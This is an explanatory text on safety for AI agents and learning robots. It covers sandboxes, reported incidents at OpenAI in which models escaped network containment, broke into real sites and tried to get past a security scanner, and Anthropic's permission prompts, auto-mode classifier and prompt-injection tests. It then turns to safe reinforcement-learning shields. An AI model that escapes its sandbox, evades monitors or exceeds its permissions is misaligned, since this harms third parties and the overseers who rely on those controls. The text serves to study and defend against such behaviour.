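A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. In training, it serves the same purpose as a simulator does for a robot. Engineers can discard the sandboxed machine after each attempt and start a fresh one, so deleting a file does no lasting harm. They also replace outside services with imitations. For example, an OpenAI agent learning to search the web was supposed to receive pages from a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

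A simulated car cannot hit a real one, but a language-model agent uses the same commands in training as it would outside, and they have real effects if the environment has a working internet connection. In July 2026 OpenAI learned of such a case from Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one exercise, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

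### How real services differ from imitations

Liu and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as an agent's score in the simulator minus its score, on the same measure, in the real environment. As with robots, the gap has several sources:

- Real users make typing errors, write in many languages and send poorly scanned documents.
- The agent may have to choose among many tools with similar names and overlapping functions.
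- Real services time out, fail halfway or return incomplete data, while imitations usually succeed at once.
- Training often rewards only a correct result, although slow or expensive calls matter in use.

These failures can have consequences beyond a lower score. For example, if a payment service times out after processing a payment, an agent trained only on requests that succeed instantly may send the payment again.

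On the effect of language, Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents had to call tools that expected English inputs. The table shows the percentage of calls with errors when users wrote in each of four languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
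| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but gave the tool a word, such as a city's name, copied in the user's language, and the tool could not process it. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause, because all five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had presumably trained on far more Chinese text.

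Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization, a technique used in robotics. Developers would vary the wording of requests, add misleading tools and make tool calls fail at random, increasing these disturbances as training proceeds. They would also reward an agent for recovering after a failed call. Liu and colleagues propose this in a research agenda and do not test how much it would narrow the gap between training and deployment.

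### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company was isolating its training machines more strictly and extending its monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

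A second failure followed on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in the network filtering during a search task and sent a question to a chatbot on the public internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

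OpenAI had prepared a *safety case* for the run, a structured, evidence-based argument that it would be safe. According to IANS, the safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, and although the second held, detection did not stop the run.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and other work in which those models used tools, until 1 October. During the pause it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of the network. It also decided to start a new training run, with further work on the model's behaviour, rather than resume training the model involved.

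### Offline training and a central halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's revised safeguards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, inside three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI says it relies on barriers at this stage because nobody can yet train a model to behave reliably enough that its behaviour alone prevents harm. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one.

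Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers by trying to break through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among their findings. Such tests resemble adversarial training for robots and have a similar limit, because a barrier that withstands today's models may not withstand a more capable one.

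If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out such stops. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Output also stops if the Control Room itself fails. The delay occurs because the computers store each permission to run for a short time before checking it again. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

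The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem. In September, the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. An agent can send many requests in that time, and halting it afterwards does not recall them. For irreversible actions, the barriers therefore matter more than how quickly the agent is halted.

A model that passes a safety review moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and later to the public. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and replays records of earlier coding sessions to see how it behaves. Afterward, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, programs that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. This order matches the two-stage approach in robotics.

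### Permissions and approval prompts

A deployed agent has to work with real files and services, so its developers limit its *permissions*, the kinds of action it may take without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally could only read files by default and asked the user before nearly every command or change.

The safety of this arrangement depends on users reading the prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of them, and by August users were accepting 97 percent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the longer plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. Many users had also chosen to receive fewer prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission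 checks switched off.

A sandbox lets the agent ask for permission less often. The one described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent asks before going beyond these limits. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 percent.

The sandbox must limit both file access and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send private files to a stranger, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system and remove the network limit. In the online version of Claude Code, Anthropic also keeps passwords and signing keys outside the sandbox. A separate program checks each request to change shared code and adds the credentials only if the request is acceptable.

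InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) summarises the company's case for using fixed limits of this kind rather than relying on prompts or the model's judgement alone. A fixed limit works the same way however tired the user is or however badly the model behaves. But it does not block harmful actions inside the boundary. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent allowed to change a project can still damage it.

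### Comparing users with an automatic check

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a *classifier*, a second model that checks an action before the agent carries it out. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. For other actions, the classifier considers the user's request and the proposed action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to approve something dangerous.

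Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They never ran the command but recorded whether the tester approved it. The published totals break down as follows.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
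| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have caught only slightly more, 89.6 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A sandbox that removes most prompts might therefore keep users more attentive, although even attentive testers missed most of the dangerous commands. People protecting their own work might do better than these testers, who had nothing of their own at risk.

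The classifier performed worse on mistakes from real work. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. A faster, stricter version missed 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 percent for the full system. Engineers face the same trade-off between missing harmful actions and blocking harmless ones when they set the threshold of a robot's safety filter.

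Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

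### No equation for the safe set

A permission system works much like a robot's safety filter. A coding agent is easier to protect in one respect, because it can usually stop and wait, while a cart heading for a wall needs a fallback policy that brakes at once. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

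Monitoring is much harder here than for the cart, where one inequality defines the safe set. No equation gives the safe set of a computer network. Nobody has a complete model of every connected machine, and the harm an action does may depend on facts that no sensor can measure.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project). The agent found matching branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. The command would have been safe if the user had meant those branches, but they may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

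Engineers can specify a sandbox's boundary exactly, without having to determine what the user meant. An agent with no network access and no permission to change files would do little damage, but it would also be of little use. Each added permission makes the agent more useful and lets it reach more states that nobody has shown to be safe.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss a series of acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result, a weakness that probabilistic shields share. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI redesigned its safeguards after a model openly described the steps it was taking to get past a security scanner. The new system monitors how a whole session develops and can pause it. OpenAI also found that models remembered instructions less reliably in long sessions, and changed their training to correct this.

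An agent may also face *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will follow them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automatic review reduced the rate from 19 to 6 percent. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, which may have affected the comparison between companies.

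Robot engineers can often state the conditions under which a guarantee holds, such as a minimum braking rate, but a language model's new abilities can invalidate the assumptions behind an earlier test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

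## What strict safeguards cost in performance, autonomy and flexibility

Safeguards work by limiting what an agent can do, which costs something in four ways:

- **Forbidden reward:** some unsafe actions earn more than any safe one, and the agent has to give them up.
- **Conservatism:** the safeguards also block actions that would in fact have been safe.
- **Slower learning:** an agent that cannot enter certain states learns nothing from them.
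- **Lost autonomy:** people take back some of the decisions, or let the agent work only in a narrow range of conditions.

Once people have decided what counts as a failure, the agent unavoidably loses any reward it could earn only by failing. Conservatism mostly comes from poor models, so better models can reduce it. Slower learning and lost autonomy are partly avoidable.

### How a worst-case assumption slows the cart

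Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall and its policy commands a speed of 3 m/s. If the brakes can slow the cart at 2 m/s², the stopping-distance formula allows at most 2 m/s. Any filter that keeps the cart from hitting the wall must therefore cut the commanded speed by at least 1 m/s.

Suppose the engineers know only that the brakes slow the cart at between 1 and 2 m/s². If they design for the worst case, the speed limit falls by 29 percent to 1.41 m/s. If the brakes actually achieve 2 m/s², the cart loses this further 0.59 m/s because of the conservative design. A brake test could recover most of that speed, as in the ActSafe example.

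A test would not help if the floor were sometimes wet and the cart could not tell before braking. The fastest speed that is always safe would then be 1.41 m/s, and the cart would have to keep to it even on dry days. How much of a performance loss counts as conservatism therefore depends on what anyone could find out in time.

### Does safety have to cost performance?

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that making the safety requirement stricter during training reduced failures for every agent tested but also worsened task performance. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, call it a misconception that enforcing safety must limit performance. Their theorem shows that, with a perfect safety filter, long-run performance matches that of the best safe policy.

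A perfect filter slows the cart from 3 m/s to 2 m/s, which is a large loss compared with the speed the policy would choose on its own but no loss compared with the fastest safe speed. The two sides differ on this point only in what they compare the filtered agent with.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) provide figures for both comparisons in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent earns reward for visiting checkpoints around a gravity well and must not fall in. They trained the agent without a shield, with a shield given the true probabilities of every movement, and with a shield that estimated them from the agent's experience.

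| Training | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with estimated probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Shielding reduced the agent's reward by about 10.5 points even when the shield had a perfect model. Having to learn the model reduced it by another 11.6 points and made the agent hardly any safer. More than half of the total loss was therefore avoidable in principle. The avoidable share may be higher, because even the shield with the perfect model may have blocked some good, safe routes.

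### A robot hand with adjustable caution

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* measures the trade-off on a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand has ten seconds to move an object to a given position and orientation without dropping it, and then receives the next goal. A filter adds a correction to each command from the task policy. During training, the filter earned

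$$r=\frac{1}{1+w\,c}$$

for every time step on which the object stayed in the hand. Here *c* is the average squared correction across the joints, and *w* is the correction weight. If the filter changes every joint's command by half of its maximum, *c* is 0.25, and the step earns 0.67 with *w* = 2, 0.89 with *w* = 0.5 and 1 with *w* = 0. The filter does not know the goal and earns nothing when the hand reaches it.

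The researchers tested several weights in simulation, with 51,200 goals for each setting. The table gives the percentage of goals the hand reached, followed by the percentage on which it dropped the object. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and about 23 degrees of its target.

| Object | No filter | *w* = 2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 94.8, 3.7 | 94.8, 3.0 | 94.4, 2.5 | 94.3, 2.1 |
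| Lightbulb | 93.8, 6.5 | 96.9, 2.9 | 97.2, 2.4 | 97.3, 2.2 |
| Wineglass | 88.6, 6.1 | 91.5, 3.0 | 91.3, 2.5 | 90.1, 2.4 |
| Rubber duck | 92.1, 9.1 | 92.8, 7.2 | 91.3, 4.5 | 70.4, 2.5 |

The researchers chose a weight of 0.5 for the real robot because it prevented most of the drops that a weight of zero prevented, while the hand missed far fewer goals. The choice mattered most for the duck. A weight of 0.5 halved its drops and reduced the share of goals reached by less than one percentage point. Lowering the weight to zero prevented drops on another 2 percent of goals, but the hand reached 21 percent fewer goals. For the other three objects, the weight made little difference at this tolerance. With the lightbulb and the wineglass, the hand reached more goals with the filter than without it, probably because it spent less time recovering from drops.

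The paper does not explain why the duck was so different. On the real robot, the filter changed the commands for the duck by an average of 15 percent of their maximum, compared with about 9 percent for the other objects, so it disturbed the task more. When the hand had no filter and used motion capture to locate the object, it dropped the duck more often than any other object, which might explain the larger corrections. But when the hand used a depth camera instead, it dropped the wineglass four times as often as the duck, and the filter still changed the commands twice as much for the duck.

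Chance in training also affected the results. The researchers trained three filters for each object and kept the one that reached the most goals. The filter kept for the duck reached 91.3 percent of goals with a weight of 0.5, but the three averaged 80.4 percent.

In 1,200 real-world goals with motion capture, the filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4 and the number of goals reached from 1,142 to 1,098. Of the 44 goals lost, 29 involved the duck. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a drop is. If the first drop ends the job, as it might with a real wineglass, the filter improves performance. The hand reached an average of 42.9 goals out of 50 before its first drop with the filter, and 31.8 without it.

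The researchers also compared their filter with one based on reachability analysis, using the duck in simulation. At almost the same drop rate, the hand reached 82.0 percent of goals with the reachability filter and 91.3 percent with their own. The hand therefore did not have to miss those additional goals to keep the drop rate that low.

### The last few percent

For the duck, the final reduction in drops required by far the largest sacrifice. Brorholt and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed how many steps ahead their shield looked in the gravity task, where it had to estimate the probabilities.

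| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

When the shield looked 50 steps ahead instead of 6, 34 percent fewer of the episodes were unsafe, and the reward fell by about 5 points. Looking 200 steps ahead instead of 50 made another 12 percent safe but reduced the reward by 18 points. Much of this steep increase in lost reward comes from uncertainty in the shield's probability estimates, which builds up with every step it looks ahead. With the true probabilities and 100 steps, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 at almost the same level of safety.

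A short lookahead can also miss a danger. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it might slip into an unsafe state. Shields with a lookahead of up to 75 steps let it take the risky road, and 40 percent of episodes were unsafe. A shield with a 100-step lookahead kept the agent on the safe road, where its reward was 5.12 instead of 9.57.

### When a shield keeps the agent from learning

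A shield can prevent an agent from collecting evidence that an action is safe. Suppose a shield allows an action only if engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its risk of failure is at most 5 percent. Reaching that confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, but the agent cannot run any of them while the shield blocks the action.

Brorholt and colleagues counted how often agents visited each part of a simulated landscape where an ant has to walk around a predator. Agents whose shields had to estimate the risks reached the goal along a few narrow paths, and with one estimation method the agent hardly left its starting area. An agent whose shield knew the true probabilities explored much more freely around its route.

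Elnagdi (2026), in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a fixed shield on a simulated robot that had to find its way between pillars and L-shaped walls. The robot never collided, but in the two more crowded layouts it reached fewer goals than with any of the other four methods.

In other experiments, shields sped up learning. Jansen and colleagues warn that strict shields restrict exploration and can lead to worse policies, but their shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes to learn. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) studies a simple system with one variable and unknown dynamics. It proves that whenever safety limits affect the best controller, its algorithm learns at a faster rate than is possible without limits.

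A safety limit can make data more informative. If a controller always pushes in proportion to the system's position, the effects of the push and the position cannot be separated in the data. A limit that sometimes changes the push makes it vary independently of position, so the two effects can be told apart.

These results are compatible because a shield saves time when the states it blocks contain little except failures, but wastes time when the best route passes through them. A better model reduces this waste because it lets the shield allow more of the states that are safe. But some information can only be gathered in unsafe states. For example, a cart can't find out exactly how fast it can take a corner without at some point going too fast, so a shielded cart has to learn this in a simulator or do without it.

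### Decisions that go back to people

A filter that finds no safe way forward may stop the machine. Elnagdi trained a policy for a team of three simulated robots, each with its own filter, and then used it in larger teams. No robots collided in any of these tests. Teams of three reached 99 percent of their goals, teams of five 91 percent and teams of eight 70 percent, and they ran out of time on the rest. Elnagdi attributes the timeouts to the cautious filter and to conditions absent from training, in which robots blocked each other's way. In a warehouse, a person would have to clear the jam, or the operators would have to keep the teams small.

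Conservative safeguards cause much of the loss of autonomy. If a safeguard cannot determine that an action is safe, it has to block the action or ask someone, which is why most approval prompts for coding agents concern harmless commands. Better models would reduce these interruptions, but people would still have to make some decisions, because the models would not show what a user wants or which risks people are willing to accept.

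Engineers can also avoid conservatism by limiting where the agent works. If the cart runs only on dry floors, they can set its speed limit at 2 m/s. If it also runs on wet floors, where it brakes at 1 m/s², and cannot tell wet floors from dry ones, they must set the limit at 1.41 m/s everywhere. Letting the cart work in a wider range of conditions gives it more autonomy but makes it slower.

### Shields that adapt

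An adaptive shield starts out strict and relaxes as the agent learns more about its surroundings. Brorholt and colleagues assume that engineers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. Their method works as follows:

1. Count what happens each time the agent takes an action.
2. After every 1,000 episodes, use the counts to calculate a range of plausible values for each probability.
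3. Build a new shield that assumes the most dangerous values in those ranges.
4. Let the agent continue learning with the new shield. On 5 percent of steps, choose an action at random from all possible actions, including those the shield would block.

Suppose the shield allows a risk of up to 20 percent, and the data so far put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent. The shield blocks the action, but allows it if more data narrow the range to 12–18 percent.

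In most of the five simulated tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield with the true probabilities. However, the random actions in the last step are a new source of danger because nothing checks them. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these actions to ones the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the tasks, so the method's flexibility depends partly on unprotected exploration.

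Updating the shield also disrupts learning, because each new shield changes what the agent's actions do. In three tasks, the reward fell temporarily after an update. In the gravity task, the final reward was −2.32 with an update every 250 episodes. With an update every 2,000 episodes it was 12.92, but 8.2 percent of episodes were unsafe. No update interval was best for all the tasks.

Elnagdi made the shield for the robot among the pillars more flexible in another way, by replacing its absolute minimum distance from obstacles with a penalty for coming close. Elnagdi trained a second agent, the *supervisor*, to set the size of the penalty for each of four nearby obstacles. The supervisor loses a lot of reward if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, it loses reward for changing the robot's chosen action, and loses more when obstacles are far away.

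In simulation, the robot reached more goals than with the fixed shield and had almost no collisions. But there is no longer an absolute limit, so a badly chosen penalty can let the robot hit something. The supervisor also learns partly from collisions, which makes it less suitable for training on a real machine.

### Adjusting the risk level during deployment

Engineers can also make a policy cautious when it is first deployed and relax that caution as data arrive. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a policy in many simulators, together with a network that infers the type of environment from the agent's recent experience. A second component predicts the full range of an action's possible costs instead of only the average.

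A risk level η sets how much of the low end of that range the policy leaves out. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a total cost of 4, 8, 12 or 16. With η = 0, the policy uses the average of all four, which is 10. With η = 0.5, it uses the average of only 12 and 16, which is 14. A higher η makes the policy more cautious.

Han and Feng show that the real cost of the policy without this extra caution is at most

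$$d+L\,\epsilon(N),$$

where *d* is the cost budget, ε(*N*) is the expected error in identifying the environment after *N* observations, and *L* is the most that the cost can change per unit of error. The policy stays within budget if its extra caution lowers the cost by at least *L*ε(*N*). For example, if *L* is 4 and the error is 0.5, caution has to save 2 units of cost. Once more data have reduced the error to 0.1, it has to save only 0.4. Han and Feng use simulations to work out in advance which η this requires for each amount of data.

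The method was tested in 64 simulated environments not used in training. The two tasks were reaching a goal among hazards and controlling a car's speed behind a human driver. The table gives average reward and cost.

| Method | Goal task (budget 10): reward, cost | Driving (budget 20): reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable risk level | 49.6, 8.9 | 365, 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4, 11.2 | 280, 18.5 |
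| Domain randomization | 83.2, 35.9 | 405, 21.6 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9, 24.1 | 366, 27.8 |

The adjustable policy was the only one that stayed within both budgets. It also earned more reward than SPiDR on average, though the difference in the driving task is uncertain because rewards varied so much. When Han and Feng started the goal task with η = 0, the agent went over budget at first and improved only as it learned about its environment.

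The new danger is that the policy may become less cautious too soon. The schedule for η comes from simulation, so it may be wrong for an environment outside the range of the training simulators. The proof also guarantees a safe setting only after some minimum number of observations. The method assumes that the real environment stays the same, so a car that has become less cautious after learning that the road is dry will be at its least cautious when it reaches a sudden patch of ice. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for such changes in future work.

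### What engineers have to redo after a change

A safeguard may also make a machine harder to adapt to new work. The table shows what each type of change requires when the filter is separate from the task policy.

| What changes | What engineers can usually keep | What they have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The task, such as a new delivery point | The filter | Train the task policy and test it with the filter |
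| The body, such as worn brakes or a heavier load | The list of failures | Update the model, recalculate the safe set and fallback, and test everything again |
| The surroundings, such as new shelves or a wet floor | The model of any parts that stayed the same | Recalculate the safe set, check that the policy still copes, and test both |
| The list of failures, such as a new no-entry zone | The model of how the machine moves | Recalculate the safe set and test the policy with the new filter |

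Oh and colleagues point out that engineers need to calculate a filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the way the machine moves and the failures it must avoid stay the same. This makes a filter more flexible than a safety penalty in the reward, which has to be trained into each task policy. For the robot hand, training a new task policy took about 28 to 30 hours for most objects, while training a filter took about 4 hours.

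Learned filters are often less reusable than this suggests. The hand's filter worked only with the object and task policy it had trained with, so a new object required a new policy and a new filter. Even with the same object and policy, the filter could fail on a new task. When the hand had to pick up the duck from a table and set it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. The researchers could not say exactly why, but neither the policy nor the filter had trained on picking up objects.

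Exact methods have particular trouble when the surroundings change. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a safe set calculated on a grid is valid only for the environment the engineers assumed. One remedy is to calculate safe sets for many conditions in advance and choose among them at run time. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains a single network that takes the shape of a racetrack, the grip of its surface and the size of possible disturbances as inputs. The filter can then be stricter on a slippery track than on a dry one.

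Such a filter needs accurate information to work well. If a sensor wrongly indicates that the floor is dry, the cart may go too fast to stop, as it did with worn brakes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers such hidden conditions from the machine's movements and becomes stricter when its predictions are uncertain. The shield reduced violations in simulation, but it needs data from earlier operation and has not yet run on a real machine.

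Users may also want to forbid something new while a robot is working. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets them do this by giving the filter a picture of the situation to avoid. The filter compares the camera view it predicts with that picture and keeps the robot from getting too close to a match. On a real robot arm, it adapted to new pictures without retraining. But this protection depends on how the network measures similarity, so the filter may miss a dangerous situation that looks different from the picture.
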